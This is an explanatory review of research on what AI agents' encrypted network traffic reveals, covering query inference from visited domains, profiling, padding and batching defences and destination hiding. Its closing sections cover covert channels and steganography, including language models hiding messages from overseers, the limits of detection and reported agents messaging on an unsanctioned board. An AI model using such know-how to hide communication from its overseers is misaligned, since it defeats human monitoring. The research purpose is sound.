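2. They removed well-known advertising and analytics services and very small transfers, which rarely had anything to do with the question.
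3. They showed a language model, usually GPT-4o, five lists of domains together with the question behind each. Then they gave it a new list and asked it to write the question.

Two of the example lists show how much the difficulty of inferring a user's request from the sites visited varies. One contains the sites of a heating and cooling company and an online appliance shop, and the user wanted to buy a dehumidifier. The other includes Wikipedia, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, and the user asked what European leaders were doing about the eurozone crisis. An agent could have visited those three sites for almost any question about the news.

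### What "73 per cent" measures

Jeong and colleagues wanted to give credit for a guess that would send an agent to the same sites, even if it was worded quite differently. Their example is a question comparing digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. A guess about work visas in southern Europe shares few words with that question, but it would send an agent to many of the same government sites.

Their measure, OBELS, first has a language model reduce each question to one or more triplets of the form

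(intent, type of source, subject)

such as (compare, visa process, Italy). GPT-4 then compares the triplets of the real question with those of the guess and gives four grades between 0 and 1. The first is for the same kind of task, such as comparing or planning. The second is for the same type of source, the third for the same subject, and the fourth for a similar level of detail, so that "Italy" can pass for "Rome and Venice".

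The headline claim is that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. That figure matches the first two grades, which averaged 0.770 and 0.735 on one set of 20 test questions. These are average grades, not the share of questions recovered. The grade for subject averaged only 0.520, and the grading instructions describe 0.5 as "somewhat related". GPT-4 was also told to be generous with partial matches.

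In a separate check, a language model judged whether an agent given the guessed question would do essentially the same job. The average score was 0.415, just above the range defined in the instructions as only loosely connected. An observer using this method would often learn that someone was comparing medical treatments, for example, but less often which ones.

The results also depended on the questions and the agent. On another set of 20 questions, the first two grades fell to 0.585 and 0.615. They were 0.565 and 0.625 with AutoGen, and 0.540 and 0.590 with Browser-Use, an agent that operates a browser. AutoGen's records were the closest to what a real observer would collect. For GPT Researcher and Browser-Use, the researchers took the domains from the agents' own logs.

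The main figures come from an agent that used OpenAI's models, so its model calls left the machine. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Mistral. On the same questions, the grade for the task fell from 0.770 to 0.735, and the grade for the type of source rose from 0.735 to 0.745. Running the model locally therefore did almost nothing to hide the question from someone who could see the domains, which matters to anyone who runs a model at home for privacy.

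A more capable local model might reveal less, because it would need to look up less. The researchers left out some larger open-weight models partly because these often answered without searching. They also instructed Browser-Use and AutoGen to visit at least five pages, and made some vague questions more specific. The tests therefore show what leaks when an agent visits several pages to answer a detailed question. The bridge question, which takes one search and one page, would reveal far less to an observer.

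### When part of the trace is missing

An observer may see only some of an agent's connections. Jeong and colleagues tested the attack under this condition by giving it only a fraction of the visited domains. They also had a language model rate the reports the agent could write from the same fraction.

| Share of domains | Task | Type of source | Subject | Level of detail | Quality of the report |
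|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 0.650 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 | 0.615 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 | 0.395 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 0.315 | 7.65 |

The attack's scores fell little until four-fifths of the domains were missing, presumably because an agent researching one subject visits many similar sites. In the last row, only one or two of about 70 domains (2 per cent) remained, yet the guesses still scored 0.345 for the task and 0.410 for the type of source. Part of the 73 per cent is therefore probably credit that almost any sensible guess would receive.

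Timing did not consistently improve the grades, although the abstract presents the attack as using it. When the researchers added the time of each visit, the grade for the task fell from 0.770 to 0.725. Full page addresses raised it to 0.810 and the grade for the subject from 0.520 to 0.620, but an on-path observer can't see those addresses.

These results depend on several assumptions. The observer has to watch all or a good part of the session and read the domain names, which encrypted lookups and handshakes can hide. The user can't be using Tor or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a machine's traffic through an intermediary, although a VPN's operator can still see the domains. The observer also has to know which connections belong to the agent. Extra domains from a family or an office sharing the line are a worse problem than missing domains, but the tests with partial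 traces covered only missing domains.

### From questions to the person asking

Someone who watches the same connection for a week can combine several sessions to guess the user's traits. To test this, Jeong and colleagues used synthetic profiles of people, each with 32 traits such as age, occupation, religion and personality. They chose five traits per profile and had GPT-4o write questions that would reveal them, 21 to 35 in total across seven sessions. AutoGen then researched the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to guess all 32 traits from the domains AutoGen visited.

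The figure of "up to 19 of 32" traits is for the most exposed profiles. After seven sessions the typical number was 12 to 14, and after three sessions it was 6 to 10. A trait counted if the guess scored above 0.7. For numbers, the score falls in a straight line as the error grows:

score = 1 − |guess − true value| / scale

The scale was 30 years for age and $200,000 for income, so a guess eight years too high counted as a success, and so did one that missed someone's income by $50,000.

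The attack did best on health insurance, with an average score of 0.98, followed by veteran status at 0.90, employment status at 0.88 and the language spoken at home at 0.86. But more than nine in ten Americans have health insurance, and an even larger share of adults are not veterans. If the profiles resemble the American population, always guessing "insured" and "not a veteran" would do about as well on those two traits without using the traffic. Scores also rose slightly with more sessions, from 0.68 to 0.73 for occupational traits and from 0.48 to 0.56 for psychological and political ones. This is more convincing evidence because the improvement must come from the traffic.

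### Decoys and shorter searches

Jeong and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the leak. In the first, the agent researches invented questions alongside the real one. The attack's grade for the task fell from 0.770 to 0.610 with one decoy question and to 0.565 with five. This suggests that other people browsing on the same line would also make the attack less accurate. With five decoys, the attack unexpectedly did better (0.650) when the researchers shuffled the real and invented visits together, but that may be chance because there were only 20 test questions.

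The abstract reports an average reduction of 29 per cent, which matches the average fall across all six of the study's measures with five decoys. For the four OBELS grades alone, the fall is 23 per cent. Running five decoys makes the agent do six times the work, which could turn a ten-minute job on a laptop into an hour.

Decoys designed to suggest a different kind of person protected some traits from profiling better than others. The median score fell by 24 per cent for occupational traits and 8 per cent for demographic ones, but didn't change for habits and lifestyle.

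The second approach is to visit fewer sites, for example by relying on Wikipedia or on what the model already knows. This seems to be the better tradeoff, based on the table above. Cutting the number of domains to a tenth weakened the attack almost as much as adding five decoys did, and the reports' ratings hardly changed. A language model gave those ratings, and it may not have noticed a missing source that an expert would want. Still, an agent that visits 70 sites when seven would do exposes its user for little benefit.

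Neither approach stops the leak. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the only robust defense is to protect the whole connection, for example with a VPN or an anonymity network.

### What the tool request discloses

Unlike someone watching the connection from outside, the service that receives an agent's request can read its contents. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a local agent about the weather at their doctor's office. The agent works out where the office is and sends its exact coordinates to a weather service. Even though the model runs locally, a company the user may never have heard of now has the office's location and could work out from repeated requests when the appointments are.

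They presented this at PEPR, USENIX's conference on privacy engineering, in June 2026. Their early tests on a prototype smart-home agent indicated that most tool calls contained personal or sensitive details, but they gave no figures. Tests on one prototype can't show how common the problem is. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a tool can only act on what the agent sends it.

They also built a program that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and makes outgoing requests less specific. This should work well for weather requests, where the name of the town is nearly as useful as the coordinates. It can't do much to protect a search about a rare disease, because the search service needs the sensitive part of the request.

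### A model on the company's server

Many open-weight models are too large for a laptop, so a company may run one on a server that all its staff use. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how releasing a model's weights lets other organisations host it themselves.

When the model runs on a company server, the model calls cross the company's internal network. An outside internet provider can't see them, but the company's network team can see ordinary streamed traffic, with the leaks described earlier. Pouryousef and colleagues ran their tests on this kind of system, so their results may apply better to a company server than to a commercial API. If the server is in a rented data centre, or an employee works from home, the model calls cross the public internet again.

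When a company runs the model on its own server, the company rather than an outside provider can record every prompt, tool result and any reasoning the model writes. This may give an employee less privacy than a commercial service, whose staff have no particular interest in what one person at one firm is asking.

Web searches and downloads still go out to the internet. If the tools run on the laptops, the network team can tell whose agent visited which site. If they run on the server, all the visits come from one machine, and the team needs the server's logs to tell whose agent made them. In either case, if the whole office shares one public address, an outsider sees many employees' visits mixed together. This would make the attack by Jeong and colleagues harder, though a competitor or a government might be satisfied with knowing what the company as a whole is researching.

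### An agent with no connection

A local agent whose tools only read files, edit them and run programs doesn't need the internet. It can fix a bug, sort a folder of invoices or summarise a set of contracts without sending any packets. On the network, the laptop looks the same as it would if its owner were typing a letter. A traffic classifier can't detect the agent, so only evidence from the laptop itself would show that it was running.

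Being offline limits what the agent can do. It would have to answer the bridge question from memory, with no way to check the date. Its results tend to reach the network when someone emails the summary or uploads the code, but that traffic looks like any other email or upload.

An agent that runs its model locally can do some harmful work without a network. Of the three misuse tasks in ANT, attacking a web shop normally requires a network, but writing attack code doesn't, and neither does trying to break out of a sandbox on the agent's own machine. Someone observing the network might see nothing until somebody used the result.

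### How good local models are

The amount of work that can move out of providers' sight depends largely on the quality of the models people can run themselves. The best open-weight models are now close to the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

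Other comparisons give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months for January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably the better guide to performance on new tasks.

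Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and other agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for.

Large open-weight models need a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes. The most expensive MacBook Pro has 128 gigabytes of memory. A company can buy servers for such a model, but hardly anyone can run it at home.

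Laptop models are weaker but have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on that MacBook scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article says intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, but this reads too much into the scores because the tests behind the index change between versions, as Raschka points out.

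More models for personal computers followed in the second half of 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a single computer (Dent, 2026). In November, Edge0 released a model with 145 billion parameters that plans tasks, writes and runs code, and can do its core work offline (Edge0, 2026). It uses up to 29 gigabytes of memory and produces more than 80 tokens per second on a suitable laptop. That is only about 1.6 bits of memory per parameter, so the developers must have compressed the model heavily or kept part of it out of memory.

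*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running Alibaba's Qwen models at a small software company. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis didn't trust the model to work unsupervised. It sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. Newer models may do better, but in June 2026 this setup needed someone to watch it.

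A company with its own servers could already run much of its agents' work on them, where model providers can't see it. A person with a laptop could do the same for shorter and better supervised jobs. How many do so is unknown, and traffic measurements are a poor way to find out. People who use open-weight models also don't always run them locally. Someone without a server can use Kimi K3 through a hosting company, which will receive every model call in full.

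## Padding, batching and hidden destinations

Anyone who uses a hosted model has to send traffic to it, but the provider can make that traffic less informative by changing the size, number or timing of its messages. The user can also hide where the traffic goes. Each of these measures uses more bandwidth, adds delay or requires trust in another company.

McDonald and Bar Or measured three changes a provider could make, using their classifiers for questions about money laundering.

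| Change | Service tested | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Five tokens per message | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in larger pieces |
| Dummy packets | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers tested padding on live traffic, but tested the other two countermeasures by altering traces they had already recorded. They chose GPT-4o-mini for this summary because it leaked heavily and was hard to protect, so the countermeasures may protect other services better. They also tested each countermeasure alone, and a combination might work better.

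### Random padding

A provider that uses random padding adds filler of random length to every streamed message. In the reply "I need more details about your rash", the first four tokens are 1, 5, 5 and 8 characters long. With 30, 7, 45 and 12 characters of filler, an observer would measure 31, 12, 50 and 20. Padding doesn't change the number of messages or the time between them.

McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical. The score with padding was still 92.9 per cent, but small differences in score matter when the target is rare. In the main test, the same Microsoft service scored 93.4 per cent without padding, and its projected precision at 10 per cent recall was only 2.3 per cent. The researchers give no such projection for padded traffic.

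The size of the effect is also uncertain. Without padding, the same type of classifier scored 91.3 per cent on this service in the main test and 97.5 per cent in the later recording. That difference is larger than the drop the researchers measured after adding padding. However, the two recordings may have contained different shares of money-laundering questions, which alone would change the score.

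In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested how much padding is needed to hide a user's question. They ran small models with three kinds of speculative decoding and trained a classifier to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, a task with a 2 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Adding up to 48 bytes of random filler to each packet brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance for two of the methods. For the third, REST, which drafts text from a store of old conversations, accuracy fell from 100 to 27 per cent. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to chance.

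The overhead has been estimated at five to eight times the original bytes for random padding and 230 times for fixed padding. These figures count only the text of the tokens, but a real service also sends formatting with each one. In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues found about 264 bytes of formatting per token on DeepSeek's API. With that formatting included, random padding of up to 48 bytes would make a one-token message only about 9 per cent larger on average, and fixed padding would make it nearly five times as large.

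### Several tokens in one message

In this field, "batching" can mean grouping several tokens of one answer into a single message, computing many users' requests together on a server, or submitting a large set of jobs for later processing. The test in the table concerns grouped tokens.

Sending five tokens per message gives an observer one combined length and one time gap instead of five of each. The user hardly notices, because at 50 tokens per second new text still appears every tenth of a second. With groups of 50, it would appear only once a second. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the services tested. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, and they don't know why.

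Some services that already grouped their tokens still leaked, apparently for different reasons. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Turbo sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and their combined lengths were evidently still distinctive. Message sizes alone gave an AUPRC of 98.9 per cent, while timing alone never gave more than 72 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 17.7 tokens per message and leaked mainly through timing, which gave 83.4 per cent on its own and 84.0 per cent when combined with size.

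Real groups may also be less regular than simulated ones. The simulation always merged a fixed number of packets, but a service may send whatever is ready, which would put predictable passages in larger messages. Wei and colleagues' classifier relied on this kind of pattern. When they combined the tokens from 20 rounds of decoding, its accuracy fell from 65 to 9 per cent for one decoding method, but only from 100 to 52 per cent for REST. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that providers grouped tokens to reduce the number of messages or screen updates, rather than to protect privacy.

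Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how much sending tokens in small groups helps hide a conversation's topic. Their classifier sorted medical conversations with a GPT-based chatbot into ten topics with 92.0 per cent accuracy when tokens arrived one at a time. On OpenAI's API for GPT-4o, where most messages held two tokens, accuracy was 73.0 per cent. For legal conversations, the figures were 89.2 and 80.7 per cent.

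An agent could also switch streaming off, and the observer would then see one response with a total size and a delay. Streaming lets a person start reading early, but most of an agent's model calls produce tool calls that nobody needs to read as they appear. In *AI chat privacy at risk*, Paganini lists non-streaming models among the precautions for users.

### Dummy packets and constant-rate traffic

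A provider can send fake messages between the real ones. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulation, the fakes had realistic sizes and came at random intervals, roughly two for every real message. The researchers prefer this method to sending at a constant rate because real tokens still leave as soon as they are ready.

The fakes helped some services much more than others. The score of a classifier that used only sizes fell from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and from 87.8 to 70.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's servers, but rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0 to 81.7 per cent. Classifiers that used only timing lost at most eight points.

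Constant-rate traffic is more thorough because the sender transmits messages of one size at fixed intervals, using filler when it has no data to send, so neither size nor timing depends on the content. The stopping time can still reveal how long the answer was, unless the sender keeps transmitting for a while afterwards. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), a constant-rate scheme called BuFLO can in theory remove all differences, but it more than doubles the bandwidth.

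That figure comes from general research on traffic analysis, and an agent's uneven traffic could make the method harder to use. An agent that sends 1,000 bytes every 20 milliseconds would use 180 megabytes an hour even while waiting for its user, and would take 100 seconds to upload 5 megabytes.

Schemes that add less traffic give weaker protection. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) lists Walkie-Talkie, which makes the two ends take turns and adds about 31 per cent to the traffic, and WTF-PAD, which fills gaps and adds under 60 per cent. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the classifiers later tested on ANT, defeated WTF-PAD. A newer defence, WF-A2D, succeeded 97 per cent of the time against seven attacks with less than 2 per cent extra bandwidth, but a new attack may defeat it, as happened with WTF-PAD.

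NetShaper sets a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn from packet sizes and timing. The limit loosens as the same user's traffic accumulates, which is a drawback for an agent that makes a hundred model calls in a session.

Classifiers often stay accurate without any one kind of information. Pouryousef and colleagues removed packet sizes from the data their classifier used to tell ten models apart, and its accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. Removing timing instead also made no difference. Real padding would hide more than removing packet sizes did, because it would also change the size of bursts, which remained in the data. Still, they conclude that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole.

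They also tried changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent to between 75.0 and 88.8, depending on the setting. But the classifier had learned from sessions with a fixed temperature, so an observer could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining it.

### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare introduced padding on its Workers AI service in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported that token lengths leaked. It added a field named "p", filled with text of random length, to every streamed message. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own findings in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text, and Mistral uses a "p" field like Cloudflare's. Other providers declined to change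 anything or had not replied by November 2025.

OpenAI's API includes the filler by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, OpenAI's reference page for Java programmers. An agent's user may never learn which setting its developer chose. Providers can also change their defences without notice, so the list from November 2025 is only a rough guide to 2026. A new recording of a service's traffic would be better evidence.

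Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's API traffic was unpadded. This conflicts with the August fix, but they may have recorded the traffic before then. They found stronger protection on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, which grouped tokens and padded messages to several thousand bytes.

A provider's padding protects only the provider's own connection. Many applications receive the provider's stream on a server, unpack it and send the text on to the user one token at a time. The GPT-based chatbot in the topic test did this, so OpenAI's grouping of tokens did not protect the chatbot's users. An agent that runs on a laptop and calls the API directly keeps whatever protection the provider applies. For a cloud agent, protection depends on how the developer sends text from the agent's server to the user's browser.

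All of these fixes apply only to answers, so they don't change the size of an agent's uploads or the connections it opens for its tools. Upload size was the most informative feature when Pouryousef and colleagues identified the tasks of agent teams.

### Requests computed together and bulk jobs

A model server usually works on several requests at once. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how common serving programs proceed in steps. Each step processes a group of requests, up to a limit on total tokens, and the results come out together at the end, so one customer's work can delay another's. On an otherwise idle laboratory server, the researchers let one request skip 1,024 tokens of work the server had already done, and all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

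Large commercial services seem to prevent one request from noticeably affecting the delay of the next. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, sent either a very long or a very short prompt to the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by a small unrelated request. They then tried to infer from the small request's delay which prompt had come before it. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty, the scores were −0.004, −0.010 and −0.010. The prompt's own delay did reveal its length, with scores of 0.79 or higher, so the long prompt caused enough extra work to detect.

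This experiment tested what one customer can learn about another's single request. An on-path observer, by contrast, may see less regular timing because the server is handling thousands of other requests. Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server by drawing delays from a statistical distribution. On the 50 medical questions, a classifier that used only timing fell from 14.4 to 6.4 per cent accuracy. One that used packet sizes stayed at 77.6 per cent, because a busy server doesn't change the sizes. Computing requests together may therefore blur the timing, but padding is still needed to hide the sizes.

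Bulk jobs remove the stream. A customer uploads many requests at once and collects the answers later. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, the company returns the answers in a single file and charges half the usual price. OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* gives a 24-hour window and also rules out streaming. An observer would see the upload, the download and the time between them, which depends largely on when the provider runs the job and when the customer collects the results. If the file holds a thousand answers, the observer would see their total size but not the size of each one.

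The traffic classifiers described so far all worked on live sessions, so their scores can't be applied to bulk jobs. A bulk job probably leaks far less per request, but few agents could work this way because an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step. If each answer takes up to a day, a task with ten model calls could take up to ten days.

### Hiding the destination

Padding leaves the destination address visible on every packet. Several tools can hide some or all of the destination, but each one reveals that information to someone else.

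| Tool | What it hides from an on-path observer near the user | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS lookups | The names the machine looks up | The DNS operator |
| Encrypted Client Hello | The server's name in the TLS handshake | The website or its content-delivery network |
| VPN | The addresses of all destinations | The VPN's operator |
| API relay | The model provider's name and address | The relay's operator, who can also read the model calls |

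How many agents use these tools is unclear, because the studies of agent traffic recorded agents that the researchers had set up themselves.

Encrypting DNS lookups doesn't hide their pattern. Opening a modern web page sets off a series of lookups for the site itself and for its advertisers and analytics services. A\*STAR's *Encrypted but not invisible* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies websites from these lookups when they are encrypted with DNS-over-QUIC, one of several protocols for the purpose. In tests with 500 monitored sites and traces from more than 74,000 others, the classifier used the lookups alone to recognise 70 per cent of visits to the monitored sites, with a precision of 90 per cent. Adding the page's own traffic raised the share of visits recognised to about 80 per cent. Padding the packets did not stop the classifier.

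An agent that operates a full browser probably produces the same pattern. An agent that downloads only a page's text may need only one lookup, which would give a classifier much less to learn from. The classifier recognised websites, and a connection to a model's API also involves few lookups.

Encrypted Client Hello hides the destination's name but not its IP address, so it works best when many unrelated sites share an address. It could help hide OpenAI's and Mistral's APIs, which sit behind shared content-delivery networks, if both the network and the agent's software supported it. It can't hide Anthropic's API, which has its own addresses. The user also needs encrypted DNS lookups, because unencrypted ones reveal the destination's name.

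A VPN hides both the names and the addresses of destinations. The observer sees a single encrypted connection to the VPN's server, carrying the traffic of every program on the machine. This makes one agent's stream harder to pick out, but packet sizes and timing still depend on the traffic inside. Website fingerprinting has worked even over Tor, so a VPN without padding may not hide the timing of a streamed answer. McDonald and Bar Or recorded ordinary TLS connections, so their scores may not hold for traffic inside a VPN.

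The VPN's operator can still see which services the user contacts. Apple's iCloud Private Relay splits this information between two operators, so that one sees the user's IP address and the other sees the destination. It mainly covers browsing in Safari, so it wouldn't hide a coding agent's model calls.

An API relay requires much more trust, because its operator has to read each request to pass it on. In exchange, the model provider sees the relay's account instead of the user's. The provider still sees the prompts, which may contain the user's name.

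Sharing an account creates another leak. Providers save work by storing the results of processing the start of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. The answer then arrives sooner, so a fast answer can reveal that someone has recently sent the same text. Providers limit this reuse to requests from one account, but Sun and Xiao report seeing relays that put all their customers on the same account. One customer of such a relay could test whether another had recently sent a particular document, without seeing any of the other's traffic.

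## Covert channels and the limits of watching

Padding and VPNs hide details of a connection, but an observer still knows that the machine is sending something. A covert channel passes information through a medium that isn't meant to carry it, so that the communication goes unnoticed. One practical reason to use one, according to Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, is that a censor who can't read encrypted traffic can still recognise and block it. Steganography, the subject of their survey, means hiding a message inside something innocuous, such as a picture or a paragraph of ordinary text.

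Agents can also exchange undisguised messages in places nobody expects, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 on an unsanctioned message board. A disguised channel is harder to deal with because reading every message may not reveal it.

### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984; first presented in 1983) gives the standard illustration. Two prisoners want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and will punish them if he finds anything in code. They need messages that look innocent to him but carry hidden information.

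Simmons let the prisoners attach a code to each message to prove it was genuine, and found that the code could also carry a hidden message. He later summarised the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. A message with *r* bits of authentication can carry *l* hidden bits, where *l* is less than *r*, if the prisoners accept only *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery. With 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of producing a valid code. If five of those bits carry a hidden message, the forger's chance rises to one in 32,768. The visible text stays the same, and under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel would be as hard for the warden as breaking the cryptography behind it.

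When an agent uses a hosted model, the provider is closest to the warden, since it can read every model call. An on-path observer can see each message's size and timing but not its contents.

### How much every observer must miss

In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide whether it came from ordinary traffic or from altered traffic, meaning traffic with something hidden in it. If C(x) is the probability of message *x* in ordinary traffic and S(x) its probability in altered traffic, the relative entropy between them is

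D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x))

D(C‖S) is zero when the two kinds of traffic have identical statistics, and it grows as they diverge. Cachin calls a channel ε-secure if D(C‖S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if D(C‖S) is zero.

For example, suppose half of a service's ordinary messages are short and half are long, while 32 per cent of the altered ones are short and 68 per cent are long. The relative entropy is about 0.1 bits. A warden who flags every long message catches 68 per cent of the altered ones but also flags half of the ordinary ones. The warden can avoid false alarms entirely only by flagging nothing, since both lengths occur in ordinary traffic.

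Cachin's limit holds for any such test. Let α be the share of ordinary messages the observer wrongly flags and β the share of altered messages the observer misses.

1. The observer reduces each message to one of two verdicts, "ordinary" or "altered".
2. Processing data can't increase the relative entropy, so the verdicts can differ by no more than the messages did: α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε.
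3. If the observer never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the inequality becomes log₂(1 / β) ≤ ε.
4. Therefore β ≥ 2^(−ε).

With ε at 0.1, an observer who raises no false alarms misses at least 93 per cent of the altered messages. One who wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages still catches at most about 10 per cent of the altered ones. If one message in 1,000 were altered, only about 1 per cent of that second observer's alarms would be real.

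The proof makes no assumption about the observer's method, so a better classifier or a faster computer can't get around it. It also applies to an on-path observer who sees only sizes and times, since that observer can't do better than one who also sees the text.

The limit loosens if the sender keeps using the channel. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so ten messages at 0.1 bits each total 1 bit, and an observer who judges them together may miss as few as half of such senders. With a hundred messages, the minimum falls to 0.1 per cent. A coding agent can make that many tool calls in one session. These are theoretical minimums, and a real observer would still have to know how messages with hidden content differ from ordinary ones. Only a perfectly secure channel stays hidden however long it runs, because each message adds zero relative entropy.

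### What the sender has to know

To make altered traffic match ordinary traffic, the sender needs an accurate model of ordinary traffic. Such a model is hard to build for an agent's traffic, which depends on the agent's language model, its tools and how the provider is serving responses at the time.

Language models seem to solve this problem for text, because they supply a probability for every possible next word. Several published methods can preserve those probabilities exactly, which makes the result perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, but only when compared with other text from the same model. Yan and colleagues call such security tests unrealistic, because text that matches a model's output may still seem unnatural to people where it appears. For example, text that perfectly imitates a chatbot would stand out in a group chat between friends.

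They list other practical problems. In current experiments, the text often breaks off as soon as the hidden message is complete. Most methods need the sender and receiver to run the same model with full access to its probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide. Even a single hosted model may produce slightly different probabilities each time it runs the same prompt, and the receiver may then extract the wrong message. The mathematical guarantee is valid, but it assumes more controlled conditions than an agent has when working over a commercial API.

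Observers need a model of ordinary traffic too, and theirs may be worse than the sender's. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) identifies a circularity in applying the classical approach to a model's written reasoning. Researchers need harmless examples to learn what harmless reasoning looks like, but to choose them they must already know which examples hide something. Reasoning styles also differ between models, so examples collected from one model may not be useful for another.

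### Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

Anwar and colleagues describe early signs that current language models can pass hidden information. In the studies they review, models did so after researchers instructed or trained them to, and in one case the ability developed while a model was training against an overseer. Models could also reason in simple codes when asked, but did worse on more complex tasks. These studies show that models can do these things under laboratory conditions, but do not estimate how often working agents do them unprompted.

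Research on detecting hidden messages lags behind research on hiding them. Yan and colleagues count 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 of detecting them, and list only five detection methods that suit large language models. Researchers tested 46 of the 60 detectors on tweets and 43 on film reviews. An agent's traffic consists largely of code, search results and tool calls, so a detector's success on film reviews is weak evidence that it would work on that traffic.

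In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) measured how well a detector performs on different kinds of hidden message. They collected answers from two small open-weight models and made three altered versions of each answer. One version hid a message in the model's choice of successive tokens, one in the choice of synonyms and one in invisible characters. The main test used 416 texts, made up of 104 answers for which all three versions worked and their altered versions. A scanner checked for invisible characters, and a classifier assessed the wording, mainly by how predictable it was to two other language models.

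When the system flagged a text, it removed the invisible characters or had a language model reword the text. The researchers checked whether the receiver could still recover the complete message. They tried the detector at a strict setting, meant to keep false alarms near 1 per cent, and at a more sensitive one. They also tried treating every text without using the detector.

| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting | Every text treated |
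|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters: messages destroyed (of 104) | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Token choices: messages destroyed (of 104) | 51 | 104 | 104 |
| Synonyms: messages destroyed (of 104) | 1 | 72 | 103 |
| Unaltered answers changed (of 104) | 1 | 35 | 104 |

At the strict setting, the system flagged one of the 104 messages hidden in synonym choices and one of the 104 unaltered answers, so the operator could not use a flag to tell whether an answer hid a message this way. The system was much better at detecting messages hidden in token choices, but if one answer in 1,000 contained one, about 95 per cent of the flags would still be false alarms. That estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the real figure could be quite different.

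The combined score hides this unevenness. The detector's F1 across all 416 texts was 0.893 at the sensitive setting. That is only slightly better than flagging every text, which would have scored 0.857 because three-quarters of them contained hidden messages.

Messages hidden in the choice of synonyms can carry little information because, as Yan and colleagues explain, only some words have a suitable substitute. This helps the defender somewhat, but even a short message can matter if the sender and receiver have agreed in advance what it means.

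Rewriting works much better than detection here because it doesn't require finding the message first. Cachin's limit applies to an observer who only watches, so a warden who rewrites every letter can destroy messages he could never have identified. Twentieth-century censors did the same. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

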